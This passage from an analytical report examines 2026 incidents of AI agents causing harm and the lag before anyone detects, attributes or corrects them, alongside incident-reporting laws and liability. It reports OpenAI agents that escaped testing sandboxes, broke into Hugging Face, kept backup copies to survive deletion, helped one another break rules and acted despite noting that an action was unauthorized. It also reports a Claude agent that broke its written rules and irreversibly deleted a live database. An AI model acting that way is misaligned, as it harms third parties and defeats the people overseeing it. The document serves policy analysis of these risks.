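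On the German wiki, a dormant site for programmers, a moderator noticed the problem quickly, but nobody knew the cause for months. Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. The moderator began deleting them as spam on 2 June, but the agents made backup copies. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* reports that two outside researchers came across the posts in late August.

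OpenAI may have known much earlier. According to Fortune (2026), visitors linked to OpenAI came to the wiki shortly before the activity stopped, and the researchers think employees found the agents and shut them down. If so, about ten and a half weeks passed before the company confirmed the incident on 5 September. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, similar to cases it had already published. It had treated the Hugging Face incident as a security breach, which it disclosed a day after making the connection.

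Anthropic told Philadelphia police about a false tip from one of its AI models 81 days after the model submitted it. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but if detectives had believed it, they could have pursued the wrong person.

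PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its database to an AI agent faster than anyone could have intervened. The agent, running on Claude, had a problem with a password-like credential while working on a test system and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that the volume held both the live database and its backups. The company had given the agent written safety rules, but the credential it found allowed the deletion and the system did not require confirmation.

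These five are a small and biased sample. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that its own models had entered real systems, Axios reported on 30 July (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents (Tucker, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026). Outside researchers identified at least 12 more websites that OpenAI's agents seemed to have used (Nolan, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). These counts leave out misuse that no one has noticed yet, so the true average lag is probably longer.

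### What developers have to report

Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents, but most of what happened in 2026 fell outside the clearest requirements.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and some dangerous deception by a model | 15 days after discovery |
| New York | "Critical safety incidents", with similar thresholds | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
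| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days after becoming aware |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware |

California's AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the break-in at Hugging Face was exempt because it killed or injured nobody, and because the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The law's threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MIT Technology Review. California has therefore had to sue under general business and nuisance laws instead of its AI law.

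New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the 72-hour deadline when she signed the law in December 2025. A shorter deadline would not have brought the Hugging Face break-in to light any sooner, because the incident would have fallen below the threshold.

The European Union's thresholds are lower. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets the deadlines in the table. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission would not give the date of OpenAI's report, so outsiders cannot judge whether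 it was prompt.

One gap in the European rules is incidents such as thousands of stray posts on a dormant website, which are neither a cybersecurity breach nor an obvious serious harm. Another is that the rules may not cover models still in testing. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a developer's duties begin with the first large training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the act regulates products on the market and that nobody agrees how it applies to unreleased models. Soares treats OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems incident as a breach of the act, while MIT Technology Review thought the company probably had no legal duty to disclose it.

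All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't limit the detection lag. Unlike the discovery rule, they don't consider what someone should have known, so a deadline may never start for a developer that never looks at its agents' activity. The reports also go to officials, not the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, so the owner of an affected site may still not be told.

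The current reporting threshold seems too high. Some threshold is needed, because officials could not read a report on every odd thing an agent does. But OpenAI's 80 losses of control would have produced about 80 reports, and METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A small office could read that many. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on its models' behaviour, but the framework is voluntary.

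### Who is responsible for an agent

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argues that companies are responsible for what their agents do. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he compared an agent to a tool and objected to language that treats agents like people. He thinks existing consumer protection law is enough for now. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

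Ferguson also said that when companies claimed to have lost control of a system, their records later showed it doing what someone had told it to do. The PocketOS case was different because the agent broke its written rules. The company can still be responsible, since people chose the agent, connected it to their systems and left a powerful credential where the agent could find it. Ferguson's view is not yet a rule or a court decision. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed holding a company liable merely because customers could misuse its writing tool, so he doesn't seem to want developers held liable for every harm.

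Criminal law is a worse fit because the main American hacking law applies to people who gain access knowingly or intentionally, and there is no evidence that any of these companies wanted its agents to break into anything. A negligence lawsuit doesn't require that intent. Gabriel Weil told MIT Technology Review that there are plausible grounds to argue that OpenAI should have isolated its tests better and monitored them more.

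If courts adopt Ferguson's position, the attribution lag could be much shorter than in older cases. Insulation workers often had to prove which of several firms had made the asbestos they breathed. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face within a day of looking. But the victim can't do the same search because the records belong to the developer.

### A shop with an AI manager

So far, organizations run mostly by AI have been small experiments. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shop had made sales but no profit by August.

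Luna took months to recommend dismissing an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. It had written an attendance policy when the shop opened, but the policy had dropped out of its working memory. It only issued warnings and arranged training until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and reconsider. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

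Once prompted, Luna moved too fast. It recommended a replacement who might have been underqualified and had already missed an interview, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026). An AI-run organization can therefore be slow at one decision and hasty at the next, so any single speed factor is a simplification.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where the agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf where customers could see them (Willison (2026)). Staff at both businesses noticed the mistakes because they worked there. Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026), so the shop counts as AI-run only because Luna makes most of the daily decisions.

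### Reasons to expect little margin

The simplest reason for concern is how fast AI agents act. Dubach counts 17,613 recorded actions in the four and a half days of the Hugging Face campaign, or about one every 22 seconds, day and night. PocketOS's agent took nine seconds, less time than anyone would need to read an alert and respond.

Employers and courts usually control human agents with incentives, monitoring and punishment. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that these may work badly on AI agents, which make hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and scale. A fine can still deter the company behind an agent, but only if the company can predict and change what the agent will do.

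Copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a human manager with a 1 percent chance per year of making some dangerous error. About 100 managers will make it, the first one probably within days, and the others can learn from the early cases. If one AI model manages all the shops, there might instead be a 1 percent chance per year that some unusual event triggers the error in all 10,000 on the same day. The average is still 100 errors a year, but there are no early cases to learn from.

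*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower danger. Companies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, buy, pay taxes and fight. If AI can replace workers, competition may push firms to use it even if nobody wants the overall result, and people will lose some of their influence over those firms. Customers, owners and courts would remain, so the pressure on firms to correct harm would not disappear all at once.

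This argument also applies to the detection lag. Employees have helped expose many corporate frauds, but a firm with no employees has none who could report wrongdoing. Its agents might report it if their developers trained them to, but OpenAI's agents mostly helped one another break the rules. In some of their recorded reasoning, they noted that an action was probably unauthorized and then took it anyway.

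### Reasons to expect more margin

AI-run firms still depend on people and physical processes that move more slowly than the AI. Luna could place an order in seconds but had to wait for deliveries, staff and customers. A factory that makes a toxic product needs machinery, raw materials and buyers, however quickly its managers make decisions. These delays give outsiders time to notice harm, but they provide little such time when a firm deals only in software, data or money.

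Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly. After a method is invented, companies still have to build products, change their routines and satisfy regulators. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work to use it. If AI follows the same pattern, regulators will see many small failures before AI runs anything large.

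That is plausible for hospitals and power stations. It gives less protection against accidents during development, which caused four of the five incidents in the table. Neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police had adopted OpenAI's agents, so caution about new technology could not have protected them.

Agents also leave far better records than people do. Investigators could read the messages OpenAI's agents had sent one another and much of their recorded reasoning, while Alexis Pluis couldn't find the prescriptions that would have proved a claim against Purdue. Complete logs should shorten the attribution lag, but they shorten the detection lag only if someone reads them. Anthropic found some of its incidents only when the news about OpenAI prompted a search.

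A developer can then correct every copy of an agent at once. OpenAI took days to deactivate the model chiefly responsible for the break-in and delay other training, whereas removing leaded gasoline from American pumps took more than two decades after the EPA's rule. Speed still depends on the developer's willingness to act, and a company that earns money from a harmful agent may be no quicker to withdraw it than Purdue was with OxyContin.

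People defending against agents can use AI too. OpenAI (2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team and Hugging Face's own agents stopped the intrusion and had already started reconstructing it with open-source models when OpenAI contacted them. Hugging Face had full access to its own servers and could cut off an intruder at once. Regulators could use similar tools, but they would still need data from the company and the legal power to act.

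### Margins for reversible and irreversible acts

Suppose an organization's harm would become intolerable after ten years at ordinary speed, and so after 10/k years at k times that speed. For each lag, the table shows the speed at which the harm would become intolerable just as the lag ended, assuming the lag stays the same.

| Interval | Length | Speed at which the margin is zero |
|---|---|---|
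| Break-in to cut-off at Hugging Face | 2.5 days | 1,460 times normal |
| First posts on the German wiki to main halt | 29 days | 126 times |
| False tip to notice to Philadelphia police | 81 days | 45 times |
| First action against Hugging Face to California's lawsuit | 130 days | 28 times |
| Drug approval to first safety action | 4.2 years | 2.4 times |
| Start of accounting fraud to first SEC charge | 5.5 years | 1.8 times |
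| Start of work on an OSHA standard to final rule | 7.75 years | 1.3 times |
| Creation to near-completion of a large MDL | 9 years | 1.1 times |

The ten-year figure is arbitrary, and halving it would halve every speed in the last column. Several of the intervals also end before anything is corrected; California's lawsuit, for example, has not yet forced OpenAI to do anything. Some lags would shrink, because faster harm is often easier to see, but these adjustments would not close the gap between the top and bottom rows. Lawsuits and new rules would fail against an organization three times faster than today's, while a victim that can cut off an agent directly could cope with one that was hundreds of times faster.

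This calculation suits harm that builds up gradually and can be repaired along the way. A shop can refund customers it has overcharged, and a moderator can delete stray posts. Each repair lowers the total harm, so a correction that takes weeks may be good enough.

An irreversible act can reach the limit in a single step. PocketOS's database and backups were gone after nine seconds, so even a response as fast as Hugging Face's would have come about two and a half days too late. The Hugging Face break-in caused both reversible and irreversible harm. The company could cancel stolen passwords, but some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset, and nobody can make people forget or delete what they have already downloaded.

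A compulsory waiting period before irreversible acts can create a margin. If the storage company had held every deletion of a live database for 72 hours, PocketOS would have had three days to cancel it. A lag of two and a half days would then have left a margin of 12 hours. The rule would cause little disruption, because companies rarely delete whole databases in a hurry. It would be much more disruptive for share trades or emergency repairs, where waiting can itself do harm, and it would not help if nobody checked the queue for 81 days.

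Waiting periods and logs would not help much with a product like the floor sealant, because the injuries don't appear until about five years after exposure.
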